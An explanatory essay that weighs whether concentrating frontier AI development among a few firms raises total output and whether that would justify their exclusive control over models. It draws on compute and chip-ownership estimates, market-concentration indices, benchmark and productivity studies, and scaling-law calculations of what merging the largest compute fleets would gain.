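# Does concentrating frontier AI development raise total output, and does that justify control?

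## What does the claim say, and who develops frontier AI now?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few organisations train them. In late 2026 the leaders are three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, SpaceXAI (the AI arm of the rocket company SpaceX, formerly the separate firm xAI) and a few Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI are behind them. One argument for leaving the work to so few organisations combines an economic claim, that concentrating development raises total output, with a political claim, that the higher output justifies control.

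The economic step is the claim that the world's AI chips, researchers and money would produce more under concentration, where a few developers have most of them, than under dispersed development, where many independent developers divide up the same resources. A large developer can pool computing power for a bigger model and spread a large fixed cost over more customers. With fewer developers, fewer teams repeat each other's research, and each developer can expect enough revenue to make the investment worthwhile.

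The words "same resources" make the claim hard to test. Today's large developers mostly build better models than small ones, but they also have far more resources, so comparing the two reveals little about the effect of concentration itself. Testing the claim would require knowing what many small developers could achieve with the large ones' chips and staff divided among them.

The political part of the claim is that, because concentration raises total output, the few developers are entitled to decide alone who uses, studies, copies or builds on their models. Another version is that only a few developers should hold the models because the models could do great harm in the wrong hands.

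The claim has two steps, that concentration raises output and that higher output justifies control, and either can be false while the other is true. Physicists learn more from one large particle collider than from twenty small ones, but nobody infers that the collider's operator may keep the data to itself. Conversely, even if producing more did entitle a developer to control, that principle would not apply if twenty mid-sized developers achieved as much as three large ones. A defender of control would then have to argue instead from the danger, or from some claim that developers have to whatever they make, and neither argument depends on which arrangement produces more.

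### Compute, training and the scaling law

Training produces a model. The developer starts with a program that contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or "weights". The program predicts pieces of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time a user asks it something. Both need computing power, or "compute", and so do the many experiments that come before a big training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and training combined. In 2024, research and training took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs.

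Compute matters to the economic step because of an empirical regularity, the scaling law:

L = A·C^(−α)

Here C is the compute used to train a model, and L is the model's prediction error above its floor. The floor is the error that would remain however much compute the developer used, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α are positive constants that developers estimate by fitting the curve to a series of training runs. Multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts L by the same percentage.

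If α = 0.15, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the compute multiplies L by 2^(−0.15), or about 0.90, removing about a tenth of the reducible error. Ten times the compute removes about 29% of it, and halving the error takes roughly a hundred times the compute. Advocates of pooling can point out that more compute always reduces the error, and sceptics that each further chip reduces it by less than the last. However, prediction error is not the same as usefulness. Also, C is the compute used to train a single model, not a company's whole fleet of chips, so the effect of merging several fleets depends on how much of the total went into one model.

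Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 arithmetic operations. Such quantities are usually compared with the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, which is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At that speed, a hundred thousand H100s would need about a month for a run of Grok 4's size, but real runs take longer because chips do not reach their rated speed.

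After training a model, the developer has a file of weights that it can publish or keep private. If it publishes the file, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter it. If it keeps the file private, the model is closed, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's own service or through partners the developer has picked. People feel strongly about this choice. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in July 2026 that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

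### Three things that go by the name of concentration

"Concentration" in this debate can mean that few organisations develop frontier models, that few companies own the chips, or that the holder of a finished model alone controls access to it. These are separate facts, and a simple hypothetical world with a hundred data centres is enough to distinguish them.

Concentrated development, concentrated ownership of data centres and exclusive control over models can each exist without the other two. If a hundred owners rent all their data centres to a single lab that publishes its weights, development is fully concentrated, but ownership is dispersed and anyone can download the model. If one company owns every data centre and rents them to a hundred labs that all publish their weights, only ownership is concentrated. If a hundred labs each own a data centre and keep their models closed, neither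 development nor ownership is concentrated, but each lab has exclusive control over its own model.

Real cases are nearly as mixed. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), by the independent model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third, which put Moonshot among the few developers at the frontier. But Moonshot was so short of chips that it stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model. It also planned to give up exclusive control of K3 by releasing the weights within the month, so that others could host it on their own machines. Data centres can also be owned by one developer and used by another. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and Anthropic, a direct competitor, as its user.

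The distinction matters because people often use evidence about one kind of concentration in arguments about another. For example, a finding that large training runs are worth their cost supports having few developers, but it is irrelevant to whether those developers should keep their weights private.

### Who uses the compute

The best public figures on the developers come from Epoch AI, which estimated how much compute five of them were using at the end of December 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100 chips that would match the combined rated speed of a developer's chips. The last two columns, calculated from the median estimates, show each developer's percentage share of the five-developer total and the square of that share.

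| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

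The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose how many chips they use. OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group converted that into a number of chips. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gives 1.64 million, close to the first estimate. The Anthropic figure is less certain because it relies on a memo about Anthropic's capacity that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for its own investors, though what Epoch AI knows of Anthropic's largest data centres is consistent with a total above a million. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are hard to estimate because Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips and do not disclose how many they use for frontier AI and how many for other work, such as choosing advertisements.

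The Herfindahl index, the standard measure of market concentration, is the sum of the firms' squared percentage shares. A single firm with the whole market scores 100², or 10,000, and n equal firms score 10,000 divided by n, so five equal firms score 2,000. The five developers score about 2,200, roughly the same as four and a half equal firms. Varying the estimate for each developer within its 90% range gives an index between about 2,060, when the developers are as equal as possible, and about 2,800, when they are as unequal as possible.

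So compute among the leaders is fairly evenly spread. The index also depends heavily on who is counted, and here it covers only five American developers. Epoch AI started with these partly because it knows the American industry best. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15%. The remaining compute outside these five probably went to second-tier developers, to running open-weight models, and to other kinds of AI such as recommender systems and image generators. If the index covered the whole world, the five developers' squared shares would add up to only about 325, plus whatever the remaining users add, based on the article's reference figure of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide.

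The right number depends on the question. For the economic step, 2,200 measures how divided the frontier already is, and 325 reflects how much compute lies outside it. Neither number fits a single dominant developer, and an argument that one developer would do better than five needs evidence about a single-developer frontier, which does not exist yet.

The table is also a year old, and Epoch AI had not extended it by late November 2026. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so a year is long enough for the ranking to change. Spending is a rough guide to what has happened since. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with a reported $6.8 billion on cloud compute in the whole of 2025. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

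Both have also been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole, whose stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated what would happen if the top two developers started with a fifth of the world's compute and quadrupled their own every year while the total tripled. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. The article presents this as a naive illustration. The pace would be hard to sustain, because once the leaders had absorbed most of the supply, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year.

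### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. (The group's newsletter put the share at about two-thirds.) Of the five, only Google and Meta also have laboratories in the table above. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon.

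Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's compute, or some 5 million H100-equivalents, of which DeepMind probably used less than half. That share adds 625 points to a worldwide Herfindahl index of ownership, nearly twice what all five developers together add to the index of use. Ownership is more concentrated than frontier development, and it gives owners leverage that a count of developers doesn't measure. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic and is also one of its main suppliers of compute.

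Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. Yet two of the six developers near the top of Artificial Analysis' ranking in July 2026, Moonshot and Z AI, were Chinese. A developer evidently needs a great deal of compute to reach the frontier, but it does not have to be one of the companies that own most of the world's supply.

### Who has the best models, and who may use them

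The ranking of models changes faster than either list of chips, so in 2026 the frontier could look like a duopoly or an open field depending on the week. In early June only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a composite of tests of knowledge, coding and practical work. Six weeks later six developers did. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in October and found that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the new version. A day later a Google model took first place. By 18 November the top three models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in that order, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

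The gap between closed and open-weight models bears more directly on exclusive control, since it determines how long a developer's secret stays valuable, but measurements of it vary considerably. In October the best open-weight entry, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the leader by 3 points on the old version of the index and by 12 on the new one because the tests had changed. The new version relies more on private questions, which no developer can have trained on. The gap was widest on scientific research tasks and very hard reasoning and knowledge questions, though Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on one of the coding tests. Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights, and the best models anyone could download were 26 points behind.

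The gap looks smaller when measured in time. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own capability index in the first part of 2026, and later estimated a lag of six to seven months for hacking ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, his count put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. If these figures are roughly right, a developer that keeps its weights secret has about three to seven months before a comparable model is free to download.

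They may understate the lead, because outsiders can time only the models they can test, and a developer can hold a model back. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) noted that when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October, it was available only to users Google had selected.

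## How can a gain in output be measured?

The economic step is a claim about how much more people can do with a better model, which a lead of 12 index points or three months does not measure. Researchers can measure output at the model, by testing its abilities, or in the economy, by estimating what people gain from it. Ability tests are fairly precise, but their results are hard to convert into value. Economic estimates are in dollars, but nobody can attribute them to a particular developer, let alone to the number of developers.

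### What a model can do

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored from 0 to 100%. Once every leading model scores close to 100%, the benchmark no longer separates them, however much they differ elsewhere. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do, and that developers sometimes train their models for the test. Epoch AI therefore gave models some of its own work, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded them as it would grade its staff. The leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer ones from both companies, and none met the standard.

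A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number and so avoids the ceiling of any single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch AI's index. They assume that

score = σ(k·(θ − D))

where θ is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, k is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores gave them a capability for each of 179 models.

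The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, so a lead of two points is not necessarily worth twice as much as a lead of one. The same progress can also look steady on one measure and explosive on another. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year, which corresponded to a roughly 7.6-fold increase in the length of task a model could complete.

A single number also hides differences in what models do well. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Anyone with access to both can use the better one for each job. Dispersed development could therefore produce a lower top score and still give people a better tool for most tasks.

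Task length can be measured in time, which is a more natural unit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has no ceiling, but it depends on the success rate required. In METR's data, the horizon at 50% is about five times the horizon at 80%. It also doesn't measure volume, and a country's output depends on how many tasks its chips can run as well as on the longest task its best model can finish.

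### What people gain

One way to value AI capability in money is to track the price of a fixed level of it. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 list prices with benchmark scores. Zhu estimated that the price of processing text at constant quality fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the last six months of that period. Earlier studies that tracked the cheapest model above a fixed score found falls of between fivefold and 900-fold a year. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task.

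Zhu also left out six benchmarks that may have been in some models' training data. The ranking of models barely changed, but the measured gains in capability roughly halved under two of the three statistical treatments. A claim about total output requires knowing how much better a model is, and people can disagree widely about that even when they agree on which model is best. Prices have another weakness, since they can fall either because production became cheaper or because competition reduced the seller's profit.

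Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces, is the broadest measure. But *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) notes that the American accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists have to estimate its effect indirectly. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that the data-centre boom had raised American GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three-quarters of that paid for imports, which add nothing to American GDP. His estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes the accompanying stock-market boom.

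These figures cover the demand the boom created, mostly from building data centres and from shareholders who felt richer. They leave out what people produce with AI. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Furman's estimates also don't measure the effect of concentration, because they compare the data-centre boom with no boom. In *What If?*, Furman describes adjusting the Federal Reserve's model of the economy until it reproduces actual history, then changing one input, in this case data-centre spending, and solving the model again. That spending enters the model as a single total, so the result would be the same whether five companies or five hundred had bought the chips.

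Productivity, or output per hour of work, is closer to what the economic step is about, but AI hardly shows up in it yet. Carollo, Crane and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on national productivity growth was small so far, and that the recent pickup probably came from causes older than generative AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) that measured gains lagged behind the gains company executives perceived. If the national figures barely show the effect of AI as a whole, they cannot show the difference between two ways of organising its development.

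Many people use AI without paying, and GDP largely omits what they gain. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, which is the value of a product to its users beyond the price they pay. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each sum, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50. The median was only about $11, so a minority of users accounts for most of the value. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year for March 2026. An update on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives $183 billion for July, because there were more users, although the average user valued the tools slightly less.

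The true figure may be higher, since 12% of users refused even $500 and the calculation counts nothing above that. But the survey question was about losing every AI tool. Someone might want $100 to give up chatbots altogether and almost nothing to switch from the best one to the second best, and only the second amount matters for whether concentration is worthwhile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which is weak evidence that the typical user would not lose much by switching.

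Consumer surplus also excludes the developers' profits. The best single definition of output for the economic step is total surplus, which is the value of a product to its buyers minus the cost of producing it, regardless of who gets the difference. If a developer raises its price by $10 and every customer stays, consumer surplus falls by $10 per customer and total surplus doesn't change. Concentration raises total surplus if it makes AI more valuable, cheaper to produce or more widely used, but a developer's revenue can grow without any of these changes.

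### Why small budgets might catch up

The benefit of concentrating resources also depends on whether a bigger budget buys a lasting lead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it does not. They compare a developer that always spends the same amount on training, $1,000 in their main example, with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Applying the scaling law to each gives the gap in prediction error:

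ΔL = A·[(g_h·g_a)^t·C₀]^(−α) − A·[(g_h·g_a·g_i)^t·C₀]^(−α)

The first term is the error of the fixed-budget model and the second that of the frontier model, both measured above the floor. C₀ is the compute both start with, and t is the time in years. The yearly growth factors are g_h = 1.4 for hardware, g_a = 2.8 for algorithms and g_i = 3.57 for the frontier developer's spending. With α = 0.155 and a starting error of 100, the formula gives:

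| Years | Fixed-budget error | Frontier error | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 80.9 | 66.4 | 14.5 | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | 49.3 | 25.5 | 23.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 1.7 | 10.4 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 0.03 | 1.4 | 52 |

The gap first widens because both models start with a lot of error to remove and the frontier developer removes it faster. It then closes because the frontier model has almost nothing left to remove, while better hardware and algorithms keep improving the fixed-budget model. The gap peaks at

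t* = ln[ln(g_h·g_a·g_i) / ln(g_h·g_a)] / (α·ln g_i)

or about 3.3 years with these values. With an older estimate of α, 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years, so the timing is much less certain than the shape.

The evidence is thin. Gundlach and colleagues found that models in a fixed price range were rapidly catching up with the best models on one benchmark. For models of a fixed size, the gap seemed constant or growing, but they call those data inconclusive. They are also unsure that the argument holds for models that learn from trial and error or from data they generate themselves. Such models may keep acquiring new skills, whereas a model that only imitates human text approaches a limit.

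### "Meek" and "mighty" metrics

The last two columns of the table lead to opposite conclusions. After twenty years the difference in error is small, but the fixed-budget model makes about fifty times as much error as the frontier model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three from the earlier paper, works out which measures of performance show a closing gap and which do not.

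Let P(C) be any smooth measure of performance that never falls as training compute C rises. One developer's effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, data and hardware, grows by a factor a each year. A richer developer's grows by a larger factor b. The measure is "meek" if

P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every b > a > 1 and every starting level C₀. Otherwise it is "mighty".

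The first theorem is that every measure with an upper bound is meek. Both developers' scores keep rising towards the same limit, so the gap between them eventually shrinks, and the richer developer only approaches the limit sooner. Any test marked out of 100 is therefore meek, and when models' scores on such a test converge, the cause may be the marking scheme rather than the models.

For measures without an upper bound, the dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Taking one logarithm turns the two compute levels into t·log a + log C₀ and t·log b + log C₀, and the difference between these grows for ever. Taking a second logarithm leaves a difference that settles at the constant log(log b / log a). Fogelson and colleagues prove that an unbounded measure is meek if and only if P(C)/log log C tends to zero, provided that its growth is regular enough. (The precise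 condition is that its derivative with respect to log log C eventually only rises or only falls.)

Few unbounded measures grow slowly enough to qualify. When compute C rises a millionfold, from 10^20 to 10^26 operations, log log C (using natural logarithms) rises only from 3.83 to 4.09. Time horizons seem to grow as a power of training compute, so they are far on the mighty side.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use the same coding models. One has to check the code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible between checks. Her success rate cannot exceed 100%, so in the long run a cheap model serves her almost as well as the best one. The other wants to hand over the longest job the model can finish reliably enough. The length of a job has no limit, so he keeps gaining from larger models.

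Suppose one model gets 1% of the steps in a job wrong and another gets 0.1% wrong. Their accuracy differs by only 0.9 percentage points, but the first makes ten times as many errors. If every step has to succeed and errors are independent, the longest job a model can complete with probability q has n = log q / log(1 − ε) steps, where ε is its error rate per step. For even odds, q is 0.5. The last column of this table shows how the gap changes if the developers' compute keeps diverging as the theorem assumes.

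| Measure | 1% error | 0.1% error | Long-run gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per step | 99% | 99.9% | Vanishes |
| Chance of completing 100 steps | 37% | 90% | Vanishes |
| "Nines" of reliability | 2 | 3 | Grows |
| Steps completed with even odds | 69 | 693 | Grows |

Each model's error rate is the same in every row, but the value of the difference between them depends on what a mistake costs. At $1 a mistake, the better model saves 0.9 cents a step, and at $10,000 it saves $90. On Fogelson and colleagues' figures for the scaling law, a tenfold reduction in error takes about three million times the training compute. Merging a handful of developers would not provide nearly enough compute for that without better algorithms.

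Their projection from METR's data shows the same split over time. With their constants, four years after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the frontier model has a time horizon of about 11 hours and the fixed-budget model about 1.3 hours. On one-hour tasks, the frontier model succeeds 89% of the time and the fixed-budget model 56%. Six years after that, the horizons are about 14,000 hours and 67 hours, but the success rates on one-hour tasks are almost 100% and 97%. Fogelson and colleagues call the estimates stylised and do not offer them as forecasts.

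The benefit of concentration looks temporary if we measure success on everyday tasks, but permanent if we measure the longest project AI can complete. The right measure depends on the use. Chess programs could keep improving for a very long time, but one running on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so people who only want to beat human players gain nothing from a stronger program. By contrast, if AI can do research projects that would take people years, a model limited to week-long tasks is a poor substitute for one that can do them.

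Competition can also make revenue a misleading measure of a gain in output. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a developer with a tiny lead can win the whole contract. Its revenue then greatly overstates what its lead added to total output.

### The same resources, divided

Even with an agreed measure, nobody can observe what dispersed development would have produced. Comparing years does not help much, because the number of frontier developers changes along with total compute. Comparing countries has a similar problem, because American and Chinese developers differ in their access to chips as well as in number. Researchers could divide a small compute budget among several teams and see what they achieve, but applying the result to the frontier would require assumptions about how it scales. Every estimate of the effect of concentration therefore rests on a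 model or an analogy with another industry.

Furman's work shows how much data such a model can require. Economists estimated parts of the Federal Reserve's model from decades of data, yet Furman still warns that it tends to show small effects and that other models would give different answers. There is no comparable record of frontier AI with three developers in some years and thirty in others.

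The work on meek models does not fill the gap, because it compares budgets that grow further and further apart. If total compute C is either pooled or divided equally among n developers, each small developer has 1/n of the pooled developer's compute, however large C becomes. The dividing line between slower-growing measures, on which the pooled developer's lead shrinks, and faster-growing ones, on which it widens, then moves from log log C to log C. On a measure that rises in proportion to log C, the lead over each small developer is constant and proportional to log n. If time horizons grow as a power of compute, the pooled developer's horizon stays a fixed multiple of each small developer's, so its lead in hours still widens.

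Both papers also assume that better algorithms reach every developer at the same rate, but developers produce those algorithms and can keep them secret. Dividing the large laboratories might slow algorithmic progress for everyone, or speed it up by letting more teams try different ideas. The formulas omit both effects because they take the rate of progress as given.

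## Does pooling compute produce more capable models?

A training run can use only the chips its developer controls. When five developers have similar numbers of chips, they train five models, each much smaller than the one they could have trained together. If larger runs produce more capable models, dividing the chips makes the best available model worse than it could have been. Customers can't make up the difference by buying access to all five models, because nobody has trained the larger one. This is the easiest argument for concentration to quantify.

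### What merging the five largest fleets would gain

The five fleets that Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025 add up to about 6.13 million H100-equivalents, or 3.5 times the 1.74 million of OpenAI, the largest. One way to judge that advantage is to ask how long a single developer would need to grow by the same factor on its own:

T = ln R / ln g

Here R is the ratio of the merged fleet to the largest single fleet, and g is the factor by which compute grows each year. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, T = ln 3.5 / ln 5, or 0.78 years. The merged developer would be about nine months ahead of where the largest developer would otherwise have been.

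Algorithms also improve during those nine months, so a single developer would match the merged developer's model before it had as large a fleet. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, matching the model would take about six and a half months.

*Trends in AI*, which Epoch AI updated in November 2026, still gives the fivefold figure. Epoch AI's 90% range is fourfold to sixfold, which puts the head start between eight and eleven months. The recent part of the trend is uncertain because Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, and the largest training run it knows of, Grok 4's, dates from the middle of that year.

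The tenfold figure was in use by 2024 and may be too low. The economist Anton Korinek used it in a talk that year, summarised in Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*, multiplying fourfold growth in compute by 2.5-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher investment and 3 for better algorithms, then rounds 11.25 down to 10. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives fivefold for compute and twofold to sixfold for algorithms, which together make tenfold to thirtyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year from better algorithms and data alone, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Multiplying that best guess by fivefold growth in compute gives fiftyfold.

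| What grows | Factor per year | Head start from merging |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI compute | 3 | 14 months |
| Frontier training compute | 5 | 9 months |
| Effective compute, usual figure | 10 | 6.5 months |
| Effective compute, Epoch AI's guess for software | 50 | 4 months |

The bottom two rows may understate the gain. Some of what looks like software progress may come from growing compute, because certain algorithms help large runs more than small ones. If all of it did, effective compute would be C^(1+s) for some positive s. The merged developer's advantage and the yearly growth would both be raised to the power 1+s, so the exponent would cancel and the head start would again be nine months.

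The top row applies once the leading developers are using most of the world's compute. Pooling saves more time when compute grows slowly. Growth may slow sooner than that because training runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. On the current trend, developers will reach that limit around 2027, and after that a larger run will need more or faster chips.

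In every row, merging increases compute once, and the merged fleet then grows no faster than the separate fleets would have. It can keep its lead, but it cannot repeat the gain because few large fleets are left to absorb.

### The assumptions behind nine months

Developers put different shares of their compute into training, although the calculation assumes the shares are equal. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) reports that serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, but less than a third of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. This difference has little effect on the result. If OpenAI gave half its fleet to research and the other four developers gave two-thirds, the merged research fleet would be 3.6 times the largest single one.

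Uncertainty about the size of the fleets matters more. Within Epoch AI's 90% ranges, the ratio could be as low as 2.3 if one developer is far ahead, or as high as 4.6 if the leaders are nearly equal. At fivefold annual growth, that is equivalent to between six and eleven months of growth.

The calculation also assumes that the merged fleet works as well as its parts do separately, which is probably too generous. Anthropic's fleet alone mixes Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Trainium accounted for about half of the fleet's power. Software tuned for one kind of chip needs rewriting for another, and chips in distant buildings exchange data slowly. If coordination wasted 30% of the merged fleet, the head start would fall to under seven months. If it wasted half, the head start would fall to about four months. The merged developer would do worse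 than OpenAI alone only if it wasted more than 70%.

Developers seem to be training models with far less compute than their own fleets could supply. At 40% of its rated speed, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed about 1.2×10^28 operations in 100 days, 24 times as many as Grok 4's training run used. Half of that fleet was busy serving users, and runs larger than Grok 4's may exist, since developers keep most of their big runs secret. Even so, a company with room for a run ten times larger does not simply need a rival's chips. It is choosing to use its compute for experiments and customers. A merger would help mainly by letting it do more of everything at once, which is what the assumption of equal shares represents.

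### How much capability the extra compute buys

A head start in compute is useful only if compute makes models better. The most direct test comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, who collected the training compute and test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The test was MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They fitted this regression:

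ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀C + period + developer + ε

The left side is the log-odds of the model's score y, corrected for guessing. C is training compute, so β is the gain in log-odds from ten times the compute. The period term measures algorithmic progress shared by all developers, and the developer term measures what one company does better than others with the same compute. ε is the remaining variation specific to each model.

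Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to compute. The share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their data, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. Company effects also contributed, but they mattered less among the top models. Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores.

The frontier result supports merging less strongly than it first appears to, because compute grew about 5,000-fold between those two models and a merger multiplies it by only 3.5. On the logarithmic scale the regression uses, a 3.5-fold increase is about 15% of a 5,000-fold increase. With β = 0.79, the estimate for all models, merging adds 0.79 × log₁₀ 3.5, or 0.43, to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to about 61%.

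That may be too optimistic for the frontier. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger models from major developers, β fell to 0.467.

| Score before merging | After, with β = 0.79 | After, with β = 0.467 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 24% |
| 50% | 61% | 56% |
| 90% | 93% | 92% |

The gain looks larger when measured by the length of tasks models can complete, which has no ceiling. Ho and colleagues' rate of progress corresponds to tasks growing 7.6 times longer each year, so a head start of six and a half to nine months would mean tasks three to five times as long. This conversion probably overstates the effect of the extra compute, because it credits that compute with a proportionate share of all recent progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and suspects that better data was the main reason.

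Differences in how efficiently developers use their compute can easily outweigh a factor of 3.5. Mertens and colleagues found that, among models from the same developer and after adjusting for release period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. Some of that spread must be noise, since it also includes errors in the compute estimates and the effects of any special tuning for the test. But if even a fraction of it is real, a merged developer that chose a poor training method for its one huge run could produce a worse model than a smaller rival.

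A merged developer could also use the best company's methods to train on everyone's chips. The estimates of the company effects are too imprecise to show how much this would add for these five developers. Companies could also share their methods without merging, by publishing or licensing them.

The compute figures for closed models are uncertain. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at about 4×10^27 operations, eight times the size of the largest run Epoch AI knows of. If GPT-4.5 was no larger than Grok 4, and β stays the same, compute's contribution to the log-odds gain since Llama 2 falls from 2.9 to 2.2. The 2.9 exceeds the total gain of 2.5 because GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently. Compute would still be the main factor, as it was when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the doubtful estimates.

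The bigger problem is that the data stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which work through a question at length before answering and now make up the frontier. Adding the ten reasoning models that Mertens and colleagues had excluded lowered the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress, though scale remained the largest factor.

One later comparison goes against the case for pooling. Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out about a month apart in the summer of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used roughly a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. That is a larger difference than merging all five fleets would create. Yet Ho and colleagues rated GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and Grok 4's at 2.51. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had made. One pair of models from different companies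 can't establish how much compute matters, but it shows that a fivefold advantage does not guarantee a better model.

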